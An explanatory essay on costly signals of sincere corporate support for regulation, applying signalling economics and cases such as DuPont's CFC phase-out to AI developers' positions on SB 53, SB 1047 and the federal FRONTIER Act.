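# Costly signals of sincere corporate support for regulation, and how AI developers measure up

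## Why a company's support for regulation is hard to read

Companies sometimes ask governments to regulate them. Oil companies have called for a carbon tax, Facebook has run advertisements asking for new internet rules, and since 2023 several developers of the most capable AI systems have also asked for regulation. Some companies want the rules they ask for, while others want the benefits of the rules or of asking for them, such as weaker competitors, a milder law than they would otherwise face, or a better reputation. Legislators deciding whose advice to take want to know which kind of company they are dealing with.

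A company's managers are in a position to know why they support a bill, but everyone else sees only what the company says and does. A company that hopes the bill will die can say "we welcome regulation" as easily as one that would gladly obey it. The usual solution is to look for costly signals, which are actions that an insincere company would lose too much by taking.

Two of OpenAI's public positions show how little a company's statements reveal about its sincerity. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for advanced AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, openly called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put duties on developers, the firms that rent them computing power, and auditors. It argued that such rules should come from the federal government.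 Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's two positions are consistent with its having supported regulation only until it faced a real bill, but also with its having wanted a federal licence all along and thought a state law a poor substitute.

In the other episode, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published its own proposal for a transparency law while state legislators were debating theirs. CSIS judged that proposal one of the two lightest of the nine it compared, and the only one without any requirement to protect models against theft or intrusion. A critic could call this an attempt to keep the legal requirements weak. CSIS was more cautious, saying that companies that endorse a light framework may prefer flexibility and do not necessarily want to do as little as possible about safety.

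### Three self-serving reasons to back a rule

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on compliance. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that brings in $100 million. The smaller company may raise its prices, slow down or leave the market, and the larger one then picks up its customers.

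In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Earlier writers had mostly treated regulation as something governments impose to protect the public. Stigler thought one benefit industries sought was control over the entry of new competitors, which politicians supplied in return for votes and money. Most people who speak of "regulatory capture" in AI have this model in mind, with established firms backing licences to keep newcomers out.

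How much an AI company can gain over its competitors from regulation depends on whom the law covers. The recent state laws reserve their heavier duties for developers above a revenue threshold. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would reserve them for developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A start-up well below those thresholds avoids most of the cost, so a large company gains little advantage over it. A large company can still gain an advantage over another large company if it already does what the law would require and the other does not.

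A company that expects some law to pass may also benefit from supporting a mild one to forestall a strict one. Once legislators have passed something, they tend to move on, and the public pressure behind the bill fades. To judge the company's support, we would have to compare the mild law with the one that would have passed without the company's help, which nobody can observe. Comparing it with no law at all can make the support look generous, but the company never expected to go unregulated.

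In the United States, Congress can forestall state regulation through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, with or without setting federal rules in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws out of a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the House released in 2026, was narrower, combining federal safety duties with a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets.

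Preemption makes endorsements of federal bills especially hard to interpret. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors promise to replace a patchwork of state rules with a uniform national standard (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A company may support that because complying with one set of rules costs less than complying with several, because it believes only the federal government can do the job, or because it expects Congress to be more lenient than the next state legislature. The motive cannot be inferred from the bill's text alone. However, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that a company seeking only to escape oversight would be unlikely to want.

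Reputation is the easiest of the three gains to get, because it does not depend on any law being passed. Customers, recruits, investors and officials may think better of a company as soon as it asks for oversight. A company with only this motive should therefore prefer to praise regulation in general, or to endorse bills that are unlikely to pass, and its support should weaken as a particular bill nears a vote. That pattern is suggestive, but a company that wanted regulation and honestly disliked the particular bill could behave the same way. This makes OpenAI's record on licensing and SB 1047 hard to interpret.

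People who stand to profit from a bill and people who think it serves the public often support it together. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in a 1983 article about regulation in general, after the example of laws that ban alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists publicly support such laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell illegally, quietly gain a day without legal competition. Politicians can please both groups, and the Baptists' reasons give the law a respectability that the bootleggers could not.

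In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI and described company heads who stood to profit from barriers to competition as the bootleggers. The comparison is imperfect because Yandle's two groups are separate people with separate motives, whereas an AI company may have both moral and financial motives, and an outsider cannot tell how much each one matters. Andreessen had a stake too, since his firm invests in technology start-ups that such barriers would hurt. People who accuse others of self-interest can be self-interested themselves, and opposition to a rule can be as hard to interpret as support for one.

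### What sincere support means

A company's support for a rule is sincere if the company would still support the rule even if it left the company commercially worse off. The support is self-serving if it lasts only while the company expects to gain, commercially or politically, from the rule or from being seen to back it.

Both definitions depend on what the company would do in circumstances that may never arise. Suppose a company supports mandatory safety audits and already pays for its own. The law would cost it almost nothing and might burden its competitors. Now suppose the audits protected the public just as well but cost this company alone $200 million a year. Its support is sincere if it would still back the law in that case, and self-serving if it would withdraw. Under current conditions, a sincere company and a self-serving one behave identically, so observers can tell them apart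 only if the law becomes more expensive for the company or the company volunteers to take on a cost.

The definitions also allow for degrees. Hardly any company would back a rule that bankrupted it, but a company that would give up a tenth of its profit for a rule supports it more firmly than one that would give up only a thousandth. Asking how much a company would give up before dropping its support is more useful than asking only whether the support is sincere.

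A company's motives are usually mixed. A founder may fear what the technology could do, while the sales department wants to sell a trusted brand and the lawyers want one set of rules instead of several. If a company gains from a rule but would also support it at a loss, its support is sincere by the definition above, although a critic would be right that it gains. A commercial benefit therefore shows only that the support could be self-serving.

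A company's sincere support doesn't make a rule good. A company that believes published safety plans are enough may campaign for a federal law that requires them but preempts stricter state laws that would have prevented more harm. Another company may back an audit requirement only to hamper a competitor, and the audit may still catch a dangerous fault. Legislators therefore have to judge the rule on its merits, whatever they conclude about the company's motive. The motive matters for other decisions, such as how far to trust the company's technical advice, whether to let it draft the details, and whether to expect its help when opponents attack the rule.

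### What policy experts told researchers in 2024

The most direct evidence of which of these gains AI companies pursue, if they are self-serving, comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February of that year. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Thirteen interviews were with Americans or people working on American policy in research or civil society, and four were with experts in the European Union and Britain. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The researchers asked what goals regulation should serve, what the companies wanted, and through which channels they tried to get it.

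Wei and colleagues defined regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a rule that benefits the public is not capture, even if a company successfully lobbied for it out of self-interest. Neither is a bad law that no company asked for.

Experts mentioned several channels of influence. Agenda-setting, or influence over which issues and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Experts also mentioned influence over academic research (10 interviews), management of the information that reaches policymakers (9), officials' deference to high-status companies (7) and influence over the media (7). When asked what drove the companies, one interviewee said "to look good" and another "to maximize their profit". Others mentioned light regulatory burdens, predictable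 rules and the freedom to continue research.

Most of the experts worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none, whereas public debate, following Stigler, had focused on the danger that big companies would seek heavy regulation to shut out small ones. The experts' examples included exemptions for particular companies, duties shifted from the developers of models to the businesses that deploy them, and attempts to narrow the European Union's AI Act by raising the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. On this evidence, when a company supports regulation, there is at least as much reason to suspect that it wants to forestall stricter rules as that it wants to raise its rivals' costs.

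The study's counts show what informed outsiders believed but don't measure how often each channel worked, because the researchers found some interviewees through their own contacts and approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. The interviews took place before any of the current US frontier-AI laws were enacted.

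Events since then are consistent with the experts' worry. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. Companies' lobbying may explain this, or legislators may have copied industry practice because they could see it was workable.

### The laws and bills

Much of the evidence about AI companies comes from their conduct towards a handful of American laws and bills. These apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that California, New York and Illinois had all enacted such laws by October 2026. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations used in training.

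- California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and requires developers to report serious safety incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.
- Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, follows the California and New York models, as Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported, and adds the yearly independent audits described in ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).
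- Illinois's SB 3444, a separate bill that has not become law, would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm if they met certain conditions.
- Massachusetts's S. 2630, still at an early stage in June 2026 according to CSIS, would have developers disclose whether they use outside evaluators without obliging them to do so.
- The federal FRONTIER Act, which would combine audits, outside assessment and emergency powers with preemption, was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee at the last action that LegiScan's *US HB9925* records, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

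## When a costly action is evidence of sincerity

Outsiders cannot see a company's motives, but they can ask whether a company with different motives would have done the same thing. If a self-serving company would also have paid for an outside audit or endorsed a strict bill, those actions are not evidence of sincerity, however much they cost.

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) works out the logic for hiring. An employer cannot tell in advance which applicants are productive. Some will be worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Applicants can buy education, which in Spence's example does not make them more productive. Each unit costs a less productive applicant 1, counting money, time and effort, and a more productive applicant only 0.5.

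Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who bought 1.5 units would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the lower wage, while a more productive applicant would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. Only the productive applicants get the education, so the employer's guess about them is right. If the requirement is y* units, the less productive stay away when 2 − y* < 1 and the more productive take part when 2 − y*/2 > 1, so any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups.

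A signal separates two kinds of sender when only one kind sends it. The signal's cost helps to separate them only if it differs between the two kinds. If education cost every job applicant the same, they would all make the same choice about whether to get it, and the employer would learn nothing from that choice. Raising the cost equally for everyone would not change this.

A signal can't distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones if both send it. Economists call this pooling, and Spence showed that it can last. If employers assume that anyone without an education is a poor worker, everyone may keep getting one, even though employers learn nothing about workers' ability from it. Something similar could happen with corporate safety policies. Once every large AI developer publishes one, a developer without one looks careless, but we can infer little about a developer from the fact that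 it has one.

A difference in cost is necessary for a signal to work, but not sufficient. If applicants could buy only one or three units of education, one unit would cost too little to deter less productive applicants, and three would cost productive applicants more than the higher wage was worth. Spence also noted that if education raised productivity enough relative to its cost, everyone would buy a lot of it, and it might stop working as a signal. This second problem matters more for companies, because many actions that look like sacrifices are also profitable.

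### A model of a company's decision

Suppose a company can support a rule at a cost of k, for example by campaigning for it or obeying it early. If the rule is adopted, the company makes a commercial gain of g, which includes any benefit from harm to its rivals. The net cost is therefore k − g. Being believed sincere is worth B to the company, in trust from customers, recruits and officials. A sincere company also cares about the rule's public result and would pay up to v for it.

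A self-serving company acts if k − g ≤ B. A sincere company acts if k − g ≤ B + v. The action separates the two when

B < k − g ≤ B + v.

Both companies here face the same cost k, whereas Spence's applicants faced different costs. The result is the same because the action gets the sincere company something that the self-serving one does not value. With B = $50 million and v = $60 million, the action separates the two companies only if its net cost is above $50 million and no higher than $110 million.

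| Cost (k) | Gain from the rule (g) | Net cost | Payoff if self-serving | Payoff if sincere | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −50 | +10 | Only the sincere company |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | +10 | +70 | Both |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | +20 | +80 | Both |
| 120 | 0 | 120 | −70 | −10 | Neither |

Someone who saw only the $100 million would rate the top two cases equally, although the spending is good evidence of sincerity in one and no evidence in the other. The difference is due entirely to g, which an observer has to estimate for each company and each rule. In the bottom row, even the sincere company stays out because the action costs more than the public result and the reputation are worth to it, so silence does not prove insincerity. A commercial gain doesn't always spoil a signal. If the rule in that row brought the company a gain of 20, the net cost would fall to 100 and only the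 sincere company would act.

The model also implies a minimum value that a company places on the public result. If the company acts at a net cost of 100 and being believed is worth 50 to it, it must value the public result at 50 or more.

The value a company places on the public result, v, gives it a reason to take a costly action only if the action helps bring that result about. A company that destroyed $100 million would lose as much as one that spent it campaigning for the rule, but destroying the money would do nothing to get the rule passed, so neither a sincere nor an insincere company would do it. Endorsing a bill that is certain to pass also does nothing to bring the result about.

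Two simplifications in the model matter in practice. One is that B stays fixed. If observers know that both kinds of company will pay 30, they should give less credit for it. Suppose half of all companies are sincere, and being believed is worth 50 multiplied by the share of acting companies that are sincere. If every company acted, being believed would be worth only 25, less than the action costs, so some self-serving companies would drop out. They would stop dropping out when two-thirds of them still acted, because 60% of acting companies would then be sincere and being believed would be worth exactly 30. Seeing a company act should therefore raise an observer's estimate of the chance that it is sincere from 50% to 60%, which makes the action weak evidence.

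The other simplification is that being believed is worth the same to both companies. A company that plans to exploit people's trust may value it more. If B were 150 for the self-serving company and still 50 for the sincere one, an action with a net cost of 120 would attract only the self-serving company. Patell and Guest (2026) found this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argued that spending money up front would not work, because an aggressive government gains more from looking restrained than a restrained one does.

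### Exceeding the rules to bring on tougher ones

Companies sometimes do more than the law requires and then ask for a stricter law. Denicolò (2008) showed in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* that this can be profitable even for a company with no concern for the public, although it looks like a sign of such concern.

In his model, two companies make the same product, using either a dirty technology or a clean one that is usually more expensive. One company can use the clean technology more cheaply than its rival. Both companies know how much the clean technology costs, but the government doesn't. The government wants to act in the public interest, so it would require the clean technology if the cost were low and leave the industry alone if the cost were high. Without more information, it would leave the industry alone.

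The company with the advantage profits from a clean-technology requirement whether the technology is cheap or expensive, because its rival's costs rise by more than its own. It would call the technology cheap in either case, so its claim isn't evidence. It can, however, adopt the technology before any law requires it, while its rival keeps using the dirty one.

Whether early adoption convinces the government depends on how much a high-cost company would lose by adopting early too. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, the clean technology adds either nothing to the advantaged company's costs or an eighth of the highest price any buyer would pay. Early adoption leaves the company's profit unchanged in the first case, but in the second, Denicolò's formulas imply that it cuts profit by about 44%, and that the requirement, once in force, lifts profit about 27% above its starting level. A high-cost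 company therefore gains from imitating a low-cost one only if the period after the law counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the period before it. Below that figure, only the low-cost company adopts early, so the government can treat early adoption as proof that the technology is cheap.

Above that level, high-cost companies have a reason to imitate low-cost ones some of the time. In the outcome Denicolò considers most reasonable, the government can no longer be sure that a company that adopts early has low costs, so it regulates only sometimes and occasionally imposes a requirement whose costs exceed its benefits.

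In Denicolò's model, only the government cares about pollution. The company adopts early entirely out of self-interest, but its adoption is still honest evidence about compliance costs. A legislator can use this evidence without deciding what motivated the company. The same is true when an AI developer pays for outside testing of its models before any law requires it. This shows that a developer in its position can afford the testing, but not that smaller rivals can. A real legislature, unlike the government in the model, may not know how much more the rule would cost those rivals.

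Denicolò pointed to the oil company Arco as a possible example. In 1992 California's air-quality regulator adopted stricter rules for petrol. The industry association strongly opposed them, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner petrol during the 1980s and had asked the regulator to base its 1996 standards on that fuel. A later study found that the industry became more concentrated after the rules tightened. This suggests that Arco may have gained at its rivals' expense, but it does not establish that Arco acted for that reason. Denicolò gave DuPont as another possible example, because it lobbied for tighter limits on ozone-depleting chemicals while holding patents on substitutes.

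Self-interest of this sort can still serve the public. In *Frontrunners and Laggards*, Urpelainen modelled companies that act voluntarily to bring about regulation that keeps new competitors out. He found that the result was not always harmful, partly because the regulator gets a better estimate of compliance costs.

A company may exceed the rules to encourage a law that would raise its rivals' costs, or to persuade legislators that no law is needed. Its later conduct can help distinguish these strategies. A company with a cost advantage would welcome the law and might lobby for it, while one trying to forestall the law would prefer that it never passed. Lobbying for a strict version is therefore evidence that the company isn't trying to forestall the law, but it doesn't show whether the company is sincere or hopes to raise its rivals' costs.

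### Whether honest signals have to be costly

The low-cost company in Denicolò's example paid nothing to adopt the clean technology early, but the government was still right to believe it. Biologists have argued for decades about whether a signal can be honest without being costly to the sender.

In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that the peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because only a strong male can survive the burden of carrying it. He later extended the idea to all animal signals, calling it the handicap principle, and argued that signals must be wasteful to be believable. Many biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which the same increase in display harms weak males more than strong ones. Grafen said his model vindicated Zahavi, and textbooks adopted the principle.

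Penn and Számadó (2019) argued in *The Handicap Principle* that Grafen had misread his own model. In the model, a weak male stays honest because a bigger display would harm him more than the extra matings would benefit him. The strong male's display is a sensible investment rather than a waste. Penn and Számadó concluded that honesty requires cheating to be costly, but that the costs honest senders actually incur are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

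Penn and Számadó also called on biologists to abandon the handicap principle. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) proposed replacing it with a theory based on trade-offs. They argued that when sender and receiver have conflicting interests, signals are honest if and only if the trade-off between the costs and benefits of signalling differs between kinds of sender. The difference can come from either the costs or the benefits. In the company model above, it comes from the benefits, because only the sincere company values v.

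A model by John Maynard Smith, the Sir Philip Sidney game, supports Zahavi's side of the argument. In the game, a child can signal to a relative that it is in need. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (2015) recounts that completely honest communication is stable in this game only if the signal is fairly costly for the child. But in the standard version, signaling costs every child the same, so a cost high enough to deter a child who is not in need also falls on one who is. Honest senders therefore bear a real cost when the cost cannot depend on whether they are honest, but they need not when it can.

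*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) also tested the rival ideas on human participants. It compared costs that fell on high-quality senders with trade-offs that varied with the sender's quality, and found that the varying trade-offs, rather than the costs, kept signals honest.

When judging a company's sincerity, what an action would have cost an insincere company matters more than what the company itself spent. A developer that intends to follow its published safety plan risks little by agreeing to heavy fines for breaking it, whereas a developer that intends to ignore the plan risks a lot. The agreement could therefore be strong evidence of sincerity even if it costs the honest developer almost nothing.

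### Four ways to make an action costly

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), the political scientist Kai Quek sorted costly signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the resulting four mechanisms to AI.

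A company ties its hands when it makes a promise that would hurt it only if broken. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to defining the safeguards for each level of risk before its models reached the level below, so it would define "ASL-4" by the time it had an "ASL-3" model. In May 2025 it treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model, but its updated policy did not publicly define ASL-4, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections for that model. A company can change the promises it writes for itself, and the penalty for doing so is whatever customers, staff and journalists choose to impose.

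Sunk costs are payments that a company makes up front and cannot recover, such as the cost of building a large testing facility, one of CSET's examples. The company can still put the facility to other uses, however. If a laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities also helps improve the product, part of its cost is not a sacrifice. The spending also does not stop the company from changing course the following year.

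Some evidence from climate policy suggests that spending is more informative than endorsements. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) compared how well 200 large European companies scored for climate disclosure with how much they emitted. Companies that used more renewable energy or invested more in environmental equipment had a smaller gap between disclosure and performance. Companies that had endorsed a well-known disclosure framework had a larger gap, but the size of this effect is uncertain because so few companies had not endorsed it. The study covers a single year and cannot show that the spending reflected sincere motives. Its renewable-energy result held under a different environmental rating, but its result for membership of a leading share index did not.

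Installment costs are costs a company will bear later, whatever it does in the meantime. A developer that promises to publish system cards, which report a model's tests and risks, takes on a cost with every release. It can later stop publishing them, publish them late, or decide that a particular model doesn't need one. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a "frontier" model, and that Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Quek observed that a sender may also need to tie its hands before anyone will believe in future installments.

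Reducible costs are paid up front, but the company can recover them by doing what it said it would. CSET's examples include investment in AI models that are easier to interpret. For a simpler example, suppose a company that backs mandatory audits gives $100 million to a trustee, who returns it after five years if the company passes its audits and keeps it otherwise. A company that expects to pass gives up only the use of the money for five years, while one that expects to fail expects to lose all of it. The deposit is no longer good evidence of sincerity if the trustee is lenient or the company can choose a friendly auditor. Investment in interpretable models has a different weakness, because it may pay for itself through better products even if the company abandons its commitments.

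Deposits and binding promises are designed to cost a pretender more than an honest company, so they meet the biologists' condition. Sunk and installment costs are the same for both, so they distinguish a sincere company from a pretender only if the sincere one values the public result enough to pay more than a pretender would.

Quek also tested how people respond to each mechanism. He asked 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over a disputed territory, and varied how much the threat cost the country on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants rated how likely it was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

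| Mechanism | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small payments made a threat more believable than a free one only if the country could recover them by following through. For installment costs, even the difference between a free threat and an expensive one was too small to rule out chance. The ratings measure what people find convincing, which may differ from what is reliable. Participants were also judging threats between countries, and CSET warned that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

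Time can weaken all four mechanisms. Patell and Guest described two ways this can happen with governments, and both apply to companies. In what they call the power shift problem, the gains from breaking a commitment may outgrow the penalty. A $100 million deposit may restrain a developer whose next model is worth $50 million in extra profit, but not one whose next model is worth $5 billion. In what they call the type shift problem, the sender itself changes. A founder may sacrifice a lot for a rule out of conviction and then be replaced by a chief executive who doesn't share it. The founder's sacrifice is poor evidence of what the successor will support.

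## First step: work out what the firm gains or loses from the rule

Before giving a company credit for a costly action, we need to estimate what the rule is worth to it (g in the model above). Outsiders can't calculate this exactly, but they can usually estimate it roughly from public information by taking five steps in order.

1. Find the exact text the company supported. "AI regulation" could mean almost anything, and a bill can change between drafts in ways that alter who gains from it.
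2. Work out what would probably have happened without that text. The alternative might be no law, a stricter law, or a law from another legislature.
3. List what the company already does that the rule would require. Those duties add little to its costs, although the company does lose the freedom to stop.
4. Estimate the new costs for the company and for its rivals, and check which rivals the rule exempts.
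5. Ask whether the company would back a version stripped of its own advantage. Sometimes legislators propose such a version, and then we can see what the company does.

### How a costly rule can be profitable

A rule that raises rivals' costs benefits a firm only if it raises them by enough compared with the firm's own. In the basic model in political scientist Amanda Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), two companies sell the same product, each decides how much to make, and a climate rule adds to the cost of every unit. A company gains from a stricter rule only if its own cost per unit rises by less than half as much as its rival's.

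Suppose nobody would pay more than $30 for the product, each $1 off the price sells one more unit, and neither company has any costs before the rule. Each company then earns $100. If the rule costs one company $1 a unit and its rival $3, the rival cuts production, the price goes up, and the first company's profit rises to about $107. If the rule costs the rival only $1.50 a unit, the first company's profit falls to about $97, even though the rule still hurts the rival more. So to show that a company gains from a rule, a critic has to show that the rule costs the company much less than its competitors.

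Kennard tested her argument on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a bill to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. The House passed it in June 2009, but it stalled in the Senate. She counted a company as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly favoured the bill. Her data covered 8,216 listed American companies in 276 industries, but gaps in the records cut her two main analyses to 2,722 and 531 companies.

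Kennard used the locations of each company's competitors to estimate how much the bill would cost them, because companies in places that depend on coal could expect larger increases in energy costs. She found that a company whose competitors were one standard deviation more exposed to coal than average was about 70% more likely than the typical company to lobby for the bill. The exposure of the company's own location made little difference. These are correlations, and location is a crude measure of cost, but we would expect this pattern if companies cared mainly about their position relative to competitors.

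In one of Kennard's examples, the aluminium producer Alcoa, which got most of its smelting power from hydroelectric dams, campaigned for the bill. Its competitor Noranda, whose only smelter used power from a utility that burned mostly coal, lobbied against it. In another, the electricity company Xcel opposed a renewable-energy standard that Colorado's voters approved in 2004. Xcel then discovered that the standard was a much heavier burden on competitors with older gas plants, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one. When a company changes sides soon after learning that it benefits from a rule, that is good evidence that its support is self-serving, though Xcel's managers may also have found the standard more workable than they had feared.

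### Using share prices to estimate the gain

Investors have money at stake in judging whether a rule will help or hurt a company, so its share price may reflect a better estimate than an outsider could make. Economists extract this estimate with an event study. They measure how the company's shares usually move with the market and use that to predict how the shares would have moved without a particular piece of news. The abnormal return is the difference between the shares' actual movement after the news and that prediction.

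Suppose a company's shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. On the day a bill passes, the market rises 1% and the shares rise 3.2%. The extra 2% is the abnormal return, or $1 billion for a company worth $50 billion. Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization* explains that regulation should lower companies' value if it stops them from overcharging, but may raise it if producers have turned the regulation to their own advantage.

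Kennard applied this method to every listed American manufacturer after the House passed the 2009 climate bill. The abnormal returns were negative on average, as expected for a costly rule. But in many industries a minority of companies had positive returns, so investors seem to have expected some manufacturers to profit from the bill.

The method has worked poorly when news leaks out slowly. *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data* (Binder, 1985) examined 20 major changes in American regulation since 1887 and found that share prices had "surprisingly little ability" to detect their effects. Investors had generally anticipated the formal announcements, so prices had already moved. Lee (2024) recommended that agencies instead study the market's reaction to unexpected developments, such as a sudden change in which companies a draft rule covers.

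Investors can also be wrong. *Anticipated versus Realized Benefits* studied a change in American trade law and found that the gains share prices implied for individual companies were poor predictors of the gains those companies actually received. This matters less for judging motives than for judging the rule, because a company that expected to profit had a self-serving reason to support the rule even if the profit never came. But investors' expectations may differ from those of the managers who decided whether to support it.

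Event studies have so far been of little use for AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were not publicly traded when California was debating SB 53, and a disclosure law has too small an effect on Google, Microsoft or Meta to show up clearly in their market value.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The American chemical company DuPont is the usual example of a company that supported an environmental rule because it expected to profit. DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont said it would stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and meanwhile argued that regulation should wait.

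*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces DuPont's later positions. The historian Ted Parson gives a partly different account in *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (Grist, 2011). Together, the two accounts show why it matters which text of a rule a company supports.

| Date | Proposal | DuPont's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | US limits on CFCs beyond aerosol sprays | Opposed, through a trade alliance it helped to organise |
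| September 1986 | A worldwide limit on CFC emissions | Supported |
| 1987 | The Montreal Protocol's 50% cut in CFCs | Objected to cuts this deep during the talks, then supported the treaty |
| March 1988 | A complete end to CFC production | Announced its own phase-out |
| 1990 | Limits on HCFCs, a group of substitutes it planned to sell | Opposed |
| 1991 | A faster US phase-out of CFCs | Encouraged |

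DuPont had good commercial reasons to change its mind in 1986. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts. The substitutes were expected to sell for five to ten times as much. They would also require difficult engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, so fewer companies could make them and profit margins would be higher. But customers would not pay the higher price while CFCs remained available, so only governments could create the market. DuPont came close to acknowledging this in September 1986, when it said that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives to commercialise substitutes, and that with such incentives they could be ready in about five years.

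The alternative to a treaty also looked bad for DuPont. One of its managers and the head of the trade alliance both believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. US producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of an earlier American ban on CFCs in aerosols, which European governments had not matched. A treaty would bind DuPont's European competitors too, so it would protect DuPont's market share better than another American ban. DuPont would still give up growth in an existing business that it could have had without regulation.

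Scholars disagree about how far DuPont had developed substitutes when it changed position. Thomas Lyon, an economist, argued in the magazine *Regulation* (2003) that DuPont held a substantial lead and benefited most when governments tightened the treaty in 1990. In his view, its voluntary phase-out raised rivals' costs by showing regulators that a ban was affordable. Parson disputed a stronger claim, that substitutes were ready before the treaty. He said the crucial advances all came after governments had agreed to the 50% cut, and that the threat of regulation had motivated the research.

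Parson traced the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 paper that James Maxwell co-wrote, based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor. In a more cautious 1997 article, Maxwell and Briscoe described DuPont's progress on substitutes as limited and reported only that European producers had suspected a breakthrough.

Patent records support Parson. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes. Both were few before 1987, and patents were not trending upward. Patents mentioning the substitutes then rose by about 400% relative to a comparison group of other industrial chemicals, or by about 135% under a second statistical method. The rise was gradual, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions should have rushed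 to patent them once the treaty was signed.

But DuPont could expect to profit even without a finished product. It had already spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It revived the programme in 1986 and spent more than $45 million in 1989 alone, in the industry's largest research effort. A company with that much money and experience could reasonably expect to develop substitutes before its competitors, even if they all started from scratch. So the patent evidence counts against the claim that compliance was easy for DuPont, but the company could still expect an advantage over smaller producers.

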